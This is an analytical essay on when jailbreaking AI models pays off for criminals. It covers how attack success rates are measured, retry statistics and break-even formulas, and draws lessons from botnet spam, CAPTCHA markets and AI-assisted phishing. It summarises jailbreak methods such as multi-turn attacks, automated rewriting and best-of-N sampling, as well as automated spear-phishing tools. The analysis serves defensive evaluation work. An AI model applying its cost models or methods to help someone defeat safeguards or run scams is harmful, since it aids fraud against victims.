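# Which Jailbreak Success Rates Matter: The Economics of Misusing AI Models

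## What a jailbreak success rate measures and when an attack pays

Developers of AI models use safeguards to keep people from using the models for fraud, hacking, weapons and other harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and produces help the developer wants it to refuse. Jailbreaks work some of the time on every major model, and researchers report how often they work as a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR).

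Whether misuse is profitable depends not only on the success rate but also on what each attempt costs, how widely one success can be reused, and what else the attacker could use. A spammer who needs a hundred tries to get one good message, but can then send it to a million people, may profit from a model that refuses 99% of the time. A swindler who needs a new jailbreak for every victim may lose money on a model that complies 10% of the time.

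### Safeguards

The most familiar safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to recognise harmful requests and decline them. OpenAI has introduced a variant called safe-completions, which is based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request is acceptable. This lets the model help as far as the policy allows.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that run alongside the model and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic sets the cybersecurity classifiers on its Fable 5 model with a safety margin, so they also block some harmless requests. The company adds access controls and offline monitoring. Stricter safeguards usually annoy more legitimate users, but the trade-off can improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

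Attackers also have to budget for account bans, which are routine. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Those figures include people who broke the terms of service or the rules on supported regions, so they don't measure how likely a jailbreaker is to lose an account.

### What the percentage counts

Studies calculate attack success rates (ASRs) in different ways. Some report the share of attempts that worked, while others report the share of harmful requests that worked at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name suggests a per-attempt rate, but most published figures are per-request rates. A per-request rate rises when testers try each request more times, because each extra try is another chance to succeed.

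Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on one of Meta's Llama 2 models, with per-request ASRs of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from sampling 392 responses to each request and keeping the best, while the 31% came from a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They also sent each request to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak and the randomness turned up, and got an ASR of 83%. In an earlier study, which used a slightly different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, and many of the others scored under 60%.

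So they set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The rates must estimate the same thing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the measurements must be valid, meaning that the test requests are harmful and the grader judges the answers correctly. Test sets include harmless requests more often than one would expect. A widely cited set of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, and models answered between 31% and 52% of that set with no jailbreak.

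ASR also depends on the length of the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single-turn prompts (one message, one answer) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts during the conversation. Across the models, single-turn ASR per prompt ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn ASR per attack from 7.89% to 88.30%. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 2.19% single-turn to 11.16% multi-turn, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 2.74% to 24.68%, so a buyer who saw only the single-turn results would have thought the two about equally resistant to attack.

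Conversation does not always help the attacker. Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often over several turns than in a single turn. The rate for Nova 2 Lite fell from about 34% to 7.89%, the lowest multi-turn rate of any model tested. A setting can matter as much as the choice of model. The multi-turn ASR for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 88.30% with reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. Conley and Chang picked deliberately hard prompts and tested bare models without the filters of a finished product, so neither the single-turn nor the multi-turn rates estimate how often real criminals succeed.

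### Who decides what worked

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, shows how much a measured success rate depends on the judge. Franco tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, trying two attacks with each request: an automated search that rewrites the request in response to the model's answers, and a single persuasive rewording. This gave 15,652 attempts per model. Five AI judges, each from a different vendor, then graded the apparent successes, and Franco counted a jailbreak when at least four of them agreed. By that count, the per-attempt ASR was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

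Franco kept every judge's vote, so the bar can move. If one vote out of five is enough, Opus 4.8's rate becomes 10.39%. If all five must agree, it is 1.37%. These are the same answers from the same model. Fable 5 stays the most robust at every bar, but the order of the other two flips: Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes suffice, and better from three votes up. (The comparison with Fable 5.1 has a further weakness, since Franco attacked it with a newer attacking model than the others faced.)

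On small open models, the measured success rate depends even more on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three such models. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded on 96.0% of requests when the judge only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but on 2.7% when an AI judge assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English, which is useless to an attacker. An attacker needs a usable output, meaning one good enough to serve the purpose, and only a judge with a similar standard comes close to counting those.

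Judge errors distort the measured ASR most when the true rate is low. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true rate is α, and the judge catches a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures, the measured rate averages *t*α + *f*(1 − α). If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge catches every real success but wrongly flags 1% of failures, the measured ASR averages about 1.1%, and about 91% of the successes it counts are really failures.

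Averages over many kinds of request also hide large differences between them. Against Fable 5.1, Franco's attacks succeeded on 45.6% of attempts at psychological manipulation. For exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw), they never succeeded against either Fable model but succeeded on 21.9% of attempts against Opus 4.8. These differences help reconcile Franco's 8.19% average for Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for that model. The average covers 55 kinds of harm, including insults, and the rate for cybersecurity requests as a whole was 1.17%. For Fable 5, the cybersecurity rate was 0.28%, which is consistent with Anthropic's verdict that breaking that model's cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

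Kaur (2026) states in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling method. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

### Retries

Most attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

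1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At *p* = 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries and a 99% chance in 500. On average, a success takes 1/*p* tries, or 100 here. Someone with a script and some patience can therefore expect a model that refuses 99 times in 100 to comply after a short delay.

That reasoning holds only if every request has the same chance of success, and in practice the chances vary. Two models can both have an average per-attempt ASR of 1% but differ under repeated attempts. On the first, every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt. On the second, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has broken 63% of requests on the first model but still only 1% on the second. A test with one attempt per request can't detect this difference because the expected ASR is 1% for both.

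Real models lie somewhere in between. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each, and half of the requests succeeded at least once according to the strictest of their three judges. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) went up to 1,000 tries per request. One attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, still had not worked for about a quarter of the requests. Some of those might never work, or they might just need 10,000 tries, and no finite test can settle which.

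Feng and colleagues handle this by letting *p* vary from request to request according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α describes how many requests have a chance close to zero. This α is unrelated to the true rate in the judge formula. With α = 0.4, a value they use in simulations, going from 100 tries to 1,000 breaks about 60% of the requests still unbroken after 100. If every request had a *p* of 1%, the same increase would cut the unbroken share from 37% to 0.004%.

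The ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did better than another on the first try but had fallen behind it by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues find that α is often below 1. In that range, the average number of tries needed for a randomly chosen request is theoretically infinite, because requests with almost no chance of success dominate the average. A sensible attacker gives up on those requests and asks for something else, if something else will do. A spammer can usually use a different message, but someone who needs a particular piece of code depends on the chance of getting that code, whatever the average is.

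### The break-even rate

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a 2025 paper, presents a simple economic model of attacks on software. The model weighs the profit from each victim and the number of victims against the upfront cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. An attack on a program with 10 million users costs more to develop than one on a program with 10,000, but nowhere near 1,000 times more, so attackers go for popular software. With jailbreaks, attackers must also pay for failed attempts.

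Suppose each attempt yields a usable output with probability *p* and costs *c*. The attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a usable output costs *c*/*p*. Finding the jailbreak in the first place costs *F*, and if it yields *n* usable outputs before the developer blocks it, each output has to carry *F*/*n* of that. On the income side, the attacker uses the output on *m* victims and pays *s* to reach each of them. A share *r* of the victims convert (they pay up, or install the malware), and each conversion is worth *v*. Profit per usable output is then

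*m*(*rv* − *s*) − *c*/*p* − *F*/*n*

Setting this to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even rate, the success rate per attempt at which the attacker's expected return equals the cost:

*p*\* = *c* / (*m*(*rv* − *s*) − *F*/*n*)

If the denominator of that fraction is zero or negative, or if *p*\* is above 100%, no success rate is high enough for the jailbreak to pay for itself. When reaching a victim costs more than the average victim yields (*s* greater than *rv*), the scheme would lose money even on a model with no safeguards. Many criminal schemes presumably fail for that reason alone.

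The cost *c* of an attempt must include the risk of a ban as well as the price of the query and the attacker's time. If the developer bans the account after a share *b* of attempts and a new account costs *A*, this risk adds *bA* to *c*. *c* must also include the work of sorting usable outputs from the rest. Anthropic notes that when only some of a jailbreak's outputs work and only an expert can tell which, the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives dollar figures for the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak that works across a whole domain of harm, which is close to *F*.

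The value of *p* should be the per-attempt success rate for the particular thing the attacker wants, scored by a judge whose bar matches "usable". Using the wrong judge can make the budget badly wrong. Someone who believed the 96.0% in Nguyen and colleagues' translation test would plan on about one round of attempts per usable output, but at 2.7% it takes about 37 rounds. Unanswered attempts also count, since the attacker pays for them. Fable 5 returned a non-empty response to only 56.1% of Franco's attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. When Franco excludes the empty responses, the automated search breaks the two models about equally often (9.7% and 10.1%). These adjusted figures are useful to a researcher asking how well a model holds up once it engages, but the attacker's costs depend on the unadjusted rate.

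### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attempt costs $0.02, each victim brings in $0.10 after the cost of reaching them (*rv* − *s* = $0.10), and the jailbreak itself is free (*F* = 0). If each usable output can be used on only one victim, the break-even rate is 0.02/0.10, or 20%. If the attacker can use the same output on 1,000 victims, it is 0.02/(1,000 × 0.10), or 0.02%.

If one attempt in ten gets the attacker's $5 account banned, the average cost of an attempt rises from $0.02 to $0.52.

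| Victims per usable output | Income per usable output | Break-even rate without bans | Break-even rate with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | 20% | never pays |
| 10 | $1 | 2% | 52% |
| 100 | $10 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | $100 | 0.02% | 0.52% |

The single-victim attack can no longer pay at any success rate, because one attempt costs more than five times what a success brings in. The thousand-victim attack still pays at any success rate above 0.52%. In this example, the bans reduce the attacker's expected revenue per dollar spent as much as cutting the success rate to one twenty-sixth would.

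Franco's rates can be compared only loosely with the thresholds in the table, because they average over many kinds of harm and one of Franco's search attempts can involve many messages and so cost more than $0.02. At Franco's rates of 2.72% for Fable 5 and 5.76% for Opus 4.8, an attacker with one victim per output loses money on both models, while an attacker with 1,000 victims per output makes money on both, with or without bans. The difference between the models changes an attacker's decision only when the threshold falls between the two rates, as it does for 100 victims with bans.

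Quick patching can make an attack unprofitable even when a low success rate would not, because the cost of finding the jailbreak is spread over the *n* usable outputs it produces before the developer blocks it. If finding it costs $1,000 and the developer blocks it after ten usable outputs, each output has to cover $100 of that cost. That is all the income an output earns in the thousand-victim attack, so nothing is left to pay for attempts. If the jailbreak lasts for 1,000 outputs, each has to cover only $1, and the break-even success rate barely rises from 0.02%.

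So far the attacker's only choice has been between jailbreaking this model and staying at home. Usually there is a next-best alternative: another company's model, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and strip of its safeguards), an existing tool, or a person who will do the work for pay. Suppose the alternative supplies an equally good output for a price *a*. The jailbroken model is then worth choosing only if *c*/*p* + *F*/*n* comes to less than *a*, which means a success rate above

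*c* / (*a* − *F*/*n*)

This is the break-even formula with the price of the alternative in place of the income. An attack is worthwhile only if its success rate clears the higher of the two thresholds. If a freelancer would write the thousand-victim message for $1, the threshold rises from 0.02% to 2% without bans, and from 0.52% to 52% with them. If an open-weight model would write it for two cents, the threshold without bans is 100%, so a jailbreak isn't worth attempting. When the jailbroken model's output is better than the alternative's, the extra income it brings is added to *a*. That extra income is the uplift, or what the model lets an attacker gain beyond the next-best alternative.

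An attacker whose success rate is below the break-even rate on income has no reason to use this model for the scheme. If the rate is above break-even but below the threshold set by the alternative, the attacker uses the alternative instead, and the victims still get the message.

Very low thresholds are also hard to test for. Kaur calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1%, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model, takes 299 independent prompts without a failure. By the same arithmetic, ruling out 0.02% takes about 15,000. AdvBench, a common test set, has 520 prompts. Kaur adds that a skilled attack team whose methods succeed often on unsafe models and seldom on safe ones needs far fewer trials, so the shortfall is worst for fixed lists of prompts. But a clean result on a list of ordinary length doesn't show that a scheme with a thousand victims would be unprofitable.

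The break-even rate applies to attackers who stop when attacks are no longer profitable. Someone who wants to spread a disease or torment a former partner isn't selling anything, so the formula has no *v*, and they may keep paying for attempts until their savings run out. For these harms, the relevant measure is expected harm, which is the number of people who try, times the chance that a given person gets usable help and carries out the plan, times the damage if that happens. Costs still matter because an expensive plan deters some people, and Nguyen and colleagues cite work that models the likelihood of execution this way. If the damage is large enough, a success rate can be unacceptable even when it is too low to interest spammers.

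## Botnet spam and CAPTCHA solving: two attacks whose costs and returns were measured

The income side of the break-even formula usually has to be guessed, because criminals don't publish their accounts. Spam is an exception because in 2008 a group of researchers in California infiltrated a working spam operation and counted its sales. Some of them later studied the businesses that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Neither attack involved a language model and the figures are old, but they are among the few measured values available for *r*, *v* and *s* (the conversion rate, the value of a conversion and the cost of reaching one person).

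### Inside the Storm botnet

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied one called Storm, which sent spam to sell pills and to infect more computers.

In Storm, a few master servers issued orders, infected machines called workers carried them out, and other infected machines called proxies passed messages between the two. Storm used any infected machine that outside computers could reach directly as a proxy, so the researchers infected eight reachable machines of their own, and Storm made them proxies. Over the following weeks, 75,869 workers connected to them.

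Each order contained a message template, a list of addresses, and lists of words and links to fill the template with. The researchers replaced the links so that anyone who clicked landed on a copy of the spammers' site. Visitors to the copied pharmacy could fill a shopping cart, but got an error page when they clicked "Checkout". Two other campaigns, one timed for April Fools' Day, offered an electronic postcard that was really Storm's malware. The copy of that site instead served a harmless program that reported it had run and then quit. Kanich and colleagues also added test addresses to the lists to see which messages got past the spam filters. They defend the method by arguing that Storm would have sent the same spam to the same people anyway, and that some of those people ended up on a safer site.

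| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Purchases attempted, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The pharmacy campaign brought in 28 orders worth $2,731.88 over 26 days, or one sale for every 12.4 million addresses. That count is slightly generous because Kanich and colleagues treated a click on "Checkout" as a sale and couldn't know whether the card would have worked. They also couldn't observe repeat customers, whose orders would raise the total. People were much more willing to run a free program than to buy pills. About one in 12 visitors to the postcard site ran the file, while one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to order.

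Three quarters of the pharmacy emails never reached a mail server, and the big providers' filters caught nearly all of those that reached them. In the test accounts, Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 14,600 into the inbox and Hotmail let in none, though Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking the providers on one short campaign. Storm kept sending this spam even though Gmail's filter stopped more than 99.99% of it, a block rate that any AI developer would be very pleased to report.

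### The sending cost at which the campaign stops paying

Dividing the revenue by the number of addresses gives $7.86 per million emails. The spammers probably kept only part of this, because online pharmacies of this kind pay a commission of about 40–50% to whoever brings in the customer. At 50%, the spammer's income is $3.93 per million emails, which is *rv* in the break-even formula, so the campaign loses money if sending costs more than that. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 28 sales, and sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about $2.60 to $5.70.

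Spammers at the time charged a little under $80 per million emails. At that price, the measured campaign would have cost about $27,800 and earned $1,366. To break even, it would have needed one sale per 610,000 emails, about 20 times the rate it got.

Kanich and colleagues think Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. The pharmacy and postcard emails went to almost identical mixes of mail providers, and addresses that Storm harvested from infected computers later turned up on both campaigns' target lists. If so, the main cost of sending would have been the labour of building and maintaining the botnet, which they guess took two or three good programmers.

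The eight proxies handled an estimated 1.5% of Storm's traffic. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day, or roughly $3.5 million a year if it had run without a break, half of which would go to the spammer. If the programmers cost $300,000 a year, sending would cost about 70 cents per million emails, well under the $3.93 threshold. The campaign could therefore earn the botnet's owners a decent profit, though anyone who rented the botnet to run it would have lost heavily. It also made much less than people had assumed. An IBM security specialist had said that Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day".

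Together, the postcard campaigns infected 541 computers with about 124 million emails, or one per 229,000. At the rental price, that is $18 of spam per infected machine. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article by Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, cites a market price of $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. The prices come from different years, but buying infected machines would be far cheaper than paying for spam to infect them. At 70 cents per million emails, though, Storm's owners could recruit a machine for about 16 cents.

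Bans do little when their targets are cheap to replace. Storm kept running despite blocklists, the closest thing in spam to an account ban, because a new machine cost 16 cents. Of the workers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used list of spamming machines. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. Many mail servers then refused their messages, but others didn't use the list, and Kanich and colleagues estimated that Storm was adding between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day.

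Storm's template had slots for different words, so one text could become hundreds of millions of slightly different emails. At a margin of $3.23 per million emails ($3.93 less the 70 cents), a template for the measured campaign was worth about $1,120. If each attempt to jailbreak a model into writing one costs 2 cents, the break-even success rate is 0.0018%, or one attempt in 56,000. No realistic test could show that a model's jailbreak success rate is lower than that. But Storm's owners wrote their pill adverts without a model in 2008, and presumably anyone could have written them a template for a few dollars. The jailbreak success rate therefore hardly matters for this scheme. Almost any rate would cover the cost of the attempts, but the attacker would gain next to nothing unless the model's text sold many more pills.

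### Attacks that nobody bothers to make

Most possible attacks never happen, even though Storm's example suggests that someone will run any attack with a success rate above zero. Dinei Florêncio and Herley try to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011).

Florêncio and Herley argue that an attacker who goes after a million people cares about the average return over everyone attacked. Security experts often reason instead from the weakest link. They would say you are in danger if your bank password is your dog's name, because someone can find out the name and empty your account. Florêncio and Herley object that this describes one determined attacker facing one victim. An attacker with a million targets would have to find out a million dogs' names, and the few accounts this opened would be worth far less than the research, since most people use a better password, have no money,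 or have no dog. Florêncio and Herley can therefore accept that plenty of people would be profitable to attack and still expect nobody to attack them.

*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that with two billion people online and, say, two million criminals, there are a thousand users for every criminal, so most people can't each have a persistent attacker. It divides attacks into scalable ones, whose cost barely grows with the number of targets, and non-scalable ones, which take some effort for each target. Only a few kinds are scalable, mainly spam, viruses and infected web pages. Attackers who use the other kinds have to be selective. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that these attacks are profitable only if a few people are worth far more than everyone else and the attacker can see who those people are.

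A thief with a stolen bank password also needs a "mule", because banks can reverse most transfers once they notice a fraud. The mule accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on in a form that can't be recalled. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits how much thieves can take. This would explain reports of stolen bank logins selling for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. A jailbreak that helped criminals steal twice as many passwords would add little to their income if they had already run out of mules.

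### Why a scammer may want fewer replies

The same reasoning gives an odd result for scams that need human labour. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, starts from a population in which a fraction *d* of people would pay up if someone worked on them. Each attempt on a person who won't pay loses *C*, and each person who does pay brings a net gain of *G*. Going after everybody is profitable only if

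*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people would pay, the gain from each has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. Herley treats spam as the special case where *C* is about zero and everyone is worth a try. (Storm's figures show that "about zero" can still be too much, since $80 per million emails was 20 times too expensive.)

When attacking everybody loses money, the scammer has to pick targets using whatever signs are visible. Suppose the scammer gives each person a score and goes after everyone above some bar. Call the share of payers above the bar *tp*, for true positives, and the share of non-payers above it *fp*, for false positives. In a population of *N* people, the expected return is

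*N* × (*d* × *tp* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *fp* × *C*)

Lowering the bar brings in more payers and more non-payers. The scammer gains by lowering it until the rise in *tp* for each unit of *fp* has dropped to (1 − *d*)*C* / (*dG*), where the extra payers bring in only as much as the extra non-payers cost. That quantity grows as *d* shrinks, so the scammer has to set a stricter bar when payers become rarer. The scammer then has fewer payers to find and passes over a larger share of them.

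In Herley's example, the gain is nine times the cost, and the score ranks a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, the best strategy catches 81.8% of the payers, or 8.18% of the population. If one in a hundred would pay, it catches 34% of the payers, or 0.34% of the population. A tenfold drop in the share of payers therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

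Better scoring would help, but it is hard to achieve. If one person in 100,000 would pay and a scammer needs one success in ten attempts, the scammer has to find signs that are about 10,000 times more common among payers than among everyone else. By the figures cited in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common in women with cancer than in women without it, and doctors have had decades to improve the test. The scammer also has to learn the signs from many past victims, but can't find those victims without already knowing the signs.

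Nigerian prince scams get around this by letting victims select themselves. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to hours of correspondence. Suppose a believable email draws 1,000 replies, ten of them from people who will eventually send $1,500, and answering each reply costs $20 in labor. The scammer takes in $15,000 and spends $20,000. Suppose an absurd email about a prince draws only 100 replies, five of them from people who will pay. The scammer now takes in $7,500 and spends $2,000. The absurd email finds half as many victims but makes a $5,500 profit instead of a $5,000 loss. Of the scam emails on one website that collects them, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country.

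Nobody has tested this explanation against sales figures like those Kanich and colleagues collected. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners with no money for anything better send most of the Nigerian emails and mostly fail, while a small number of more plausible emails make most of the profit. That would undermine the explanation of the wording, but the arithmetic about costly replies would still hold.

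Even a scheme with good average returns can ruin a small operator. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each costs $20, a scammer has a 37% chance of spending $20,000 on a thousand attempts without a single success. The scammer then can't tell whether the scheme is unprofitable or they were just unlucky. Herley suggests making this problem worse for scammers by adding fake victims who answer the emails but never pay, as some hobbyists already do by hand.

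A language model that could handle the correspondence would ease this constraint. With a gain of $1,500, cutting the cost of a failed attempt from $20 to 20 cents lowers the share of attempts that must succeed to break even from 1.3% to 0.013%. A model's refusal therefore costs this scammer much more than it would have cost Storm's operators, who needed only one short advert.

### Postage

If attackers are this sensitive to cost, a defender can try charging them. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer do a small calculation for every email, an idea later called proof of work. Herley notes that when unwanted mail greatly outnumbers legitimate mail, a small charge hurts bulk senders badly but barely affects anyone else.

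A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have made Storm's pharmacy campaign unprofitable. It comes to $10 per million emails, more than twice the commission the campaign earned on that many. Someone who sends 10,000 ordinary emails a year would pay ten cents.

Storm sent its email from other people's computers, so requiring computing time for each message would have used those owners' resources rather than the spammers'. It would still have reduced the spammers' income from each machine by slowing the rate at which it sent email, but they would not have had to buy the extra computing time. Such a requirement works best when attackers have to buy the resource it uses.

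### CAPTCHAs and the price of getting past them

CAPTCHAs require human attention, which attackers have to buy. They were originally meant to be tests that people pass and programs fail, such as reading distorted letters. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes the industry that grew up in response, which sells solutions from both software and paid people working in real time. A customer's program forwards the puzzle and gets the answer back while the web page is still waiting. Solutions cost around $1 per thousand. Accuracy matters little at that price, because a service that got one answer in five wrong would raise the cost of a correct one from 0.1 cents to 0.125 cents.

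Krebs on Security (2012) put the pay for people who solve CAPTCHAs at between about $1 and $2.88 a day. F5, a security company, had someone try the job, and that person earned roughly $0.0004 per solution. At six seconds per puzzle, a worker would solve 4,800 puzzles and earn $1.92 in an eight-hour day.

Anyone can therefore pay to have a CAPTCHA solved, and Krebs on Security concludes that CAPTCHAs are an ineffective way to prevent automated sign-ups and spam comments. Motoyama and colleagues instead judge CAPTCHAs by the cost they impose on attackers. Each one costs an attacker a tenth of a cent to get past, which keeps out any abuse that earns less than that.

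Whether a spammer can afford a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA depends on how much each solved CAPTCHA earns. If every pharmacy email had required one, solving them would have cost $1,000 per million emails, against income of $3.93, which would have made the spam unprofitable. But websites usually ask for a CAPTCHA when someone opens an account, and the account can then send many messages. At Storm's conversion rate, the spammer recovers the price of the CAPTCHA after about 250 emails, assuming that sending them is free. The spammer loses money if the mail provider closes the account after 100 emails, but if the account lasts for 10,000, the CAPTCHA adds only 10 cents per million emails.

 

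Phone verification raises the cost of an account in the same way, but by more, because the person opening it has to receive a code on a working phone number. If a verified account cost ten cents, a spammer would have to send about 25,000 emails from it at Storm's conversion rate to recover that cost. Defenders can use the market price of verified accounts to judge how well the check is working, since the price should fall whenever attackers find a cheaper way around it.

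Software also pushes down the price of solving CAPTCHAs. When people solve them, the price can't fall much below what someone will accept for a day's work, but that limit doesn't apply to programs. Before Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis published *I Am Robot*, other researchers had published a general attack on text CAPTCHAs, and Google had released a new version of its own system. *I Am Robot* used deep learning to break CAPTCHAs that ask people to recognise pictures. Attackers and websites had been adapting to each other for years, but a website can only make its puzzles as hard as its real users will tolerate. Once programs solve them as well as people do, making them harder mainly drives away customers.

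### How far the comparison with jailbreaks goes

A spam filter examines every message, so getting one Storm email past Gmail's filter did not help the next one get through. A model's safeguards examine the request and the answer, but once the attacker has saved the answer, the developer cannot control how many people receive it.

This means the same success rate can be profitable in one case and unprofitable in another. Suppose a model produced a usable spam template once in about 14,600 attempts, the rate at which the pharmacy emails reached Gmail inboxes. At 2 cents an attempt, the template would cost about $290. Spread over the measured campaign's 348 million emails, that is 84 cents per million, and the campaign would still make money. If one attempt in ten also cost the attacker a $5 account, the total would be about $7,600. That is more than the measured campaign earned, but about a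 tenth of what the whole botnet would have made from pills in the same 26 days.

A spammer who reuses a template from a jailbroken model still has to get it past Gmail's filters. Storm varied its wording because mail filters recognise copies. If simple word-swapping stopped working, a spammer might need fresh text for every few thousand emails, and would have to go back to the model each time. Better mail filters would then make the model's refusals a bigger obstacle to spammers.

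Some schemes need the model throughout. If a scammer has a model write fifty replies to each victim, the developer gets fifty chances per victim to refuse a request or close the account. This is much closer to spam filtering, and a moderate success rate per attempt can be too low for the scam to be profitable.

A jailbreak technique that works on many requests falls between botnet spam and CAPTCHA solving, but is more like CAPTCHA solving. The attacker pays for the technique once and can use it until it is blocked, so the developer can make the attack unprofitable by blocking it sooner, just as a mail provider can by closing an account before its 250th email. However, the attacker can still use any outputs saved before the jailbreak was blocked, whereas a closed account can't send any more spam.

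## Phishing and scams written with AI

Storm's owners wrote the one short advert they needed without a model, but phishing and other scams can take much more writing. A phisher poses as a bank, a charity or a colleague to get someone to click a link and hand over a password or money, and a spear phisher tailors each message to its reader. Some scams need a conversation that lasts for minutes or months. Language models can now write these messages and hold these conversations, and refusals are supposed to prevent that.

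An attacker who uses a model for phishing makes money only if the model writes the message, a mail provider lets it through, the reader clicks, and the click leads to a payment that the attacker can keep. Researchers have measured the early steps much better than the last one.

### The price of a message

*Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave one of the first estimates of what a scam email costs to generate. An email cost $0.0064 at OpenAI's price for one of its models at the time. ChatGPT had no published price yet, so the paper used a public estimate of its running costs and got $0.016. It estimated $0.10 for a message written by a person, based on the length of a typical call and the lowest call-centre wage on record, about $1.80 an hour after adjusting for inflation. A second method, based on what people earn for writing summaries, gave $0.15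 to $0.45.

These figures cover only the writing, not the work of getting a model to comply. In early 2023 that took little work. OpenAI's filters let through every scam request Kang and colleagues tried and 60% of the phishing requests, without a jailbreak. Refusals have become more common since then, and the price of the writing has fallen further. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of a personalised email at between 0.2 and 0.4 cents.

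The saving matters most to a spear phisher, who needs a new text for every target.

### From generic emails to automated spear phishing

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, compared four ways of writing a phishing email. They sent a fake Starbucks offer to 112 people recruited around a university, who expected marketing emails. Generic phishing emails got clicks from 19–28% of recipients, emails by GPT-4 from 30–44%, and emails that people wrote using a set of rules about credibility and relevance from 69–79%. Emails written with both GPT-4 and those rules got clicks from 43–81%. The low end of each range counts everyone, and the high end leaves out people who showed no sign of reading their email.

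They then calculated how much a click must be worth for each method to be profitable, assuming the attacker's time is worth $100 an hour and sending is free.

| Method | Time to prepare 112 emails | Click rate assumed | Break-even income per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 15 minutes | 19% | $1.17 |
| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 30% | $0.25 |
| GPT-4 with the rules | 127 minutes | 43% | $4.40 |
| By hand with the rules | 590 minutes | 66% | $13.30 |

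The handmade emails worked best but were by far the worst value, because they took nearly ten hours of work. Generic emails would be better value with more than 112 recipients, because the same text can be sent to everyone.

A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, they built a tool that searched the web for each target, wrote a profile, and composed and sent an email based on it. They tested it on 101 volunteers in four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12%, emails by human experts from 54%, fully automated emails from 54%, and automated emails that a person had checked from 56%. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the targets. Researching and writing by hand took about 34 minutes per person, whereas the tool cost about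 four cents.

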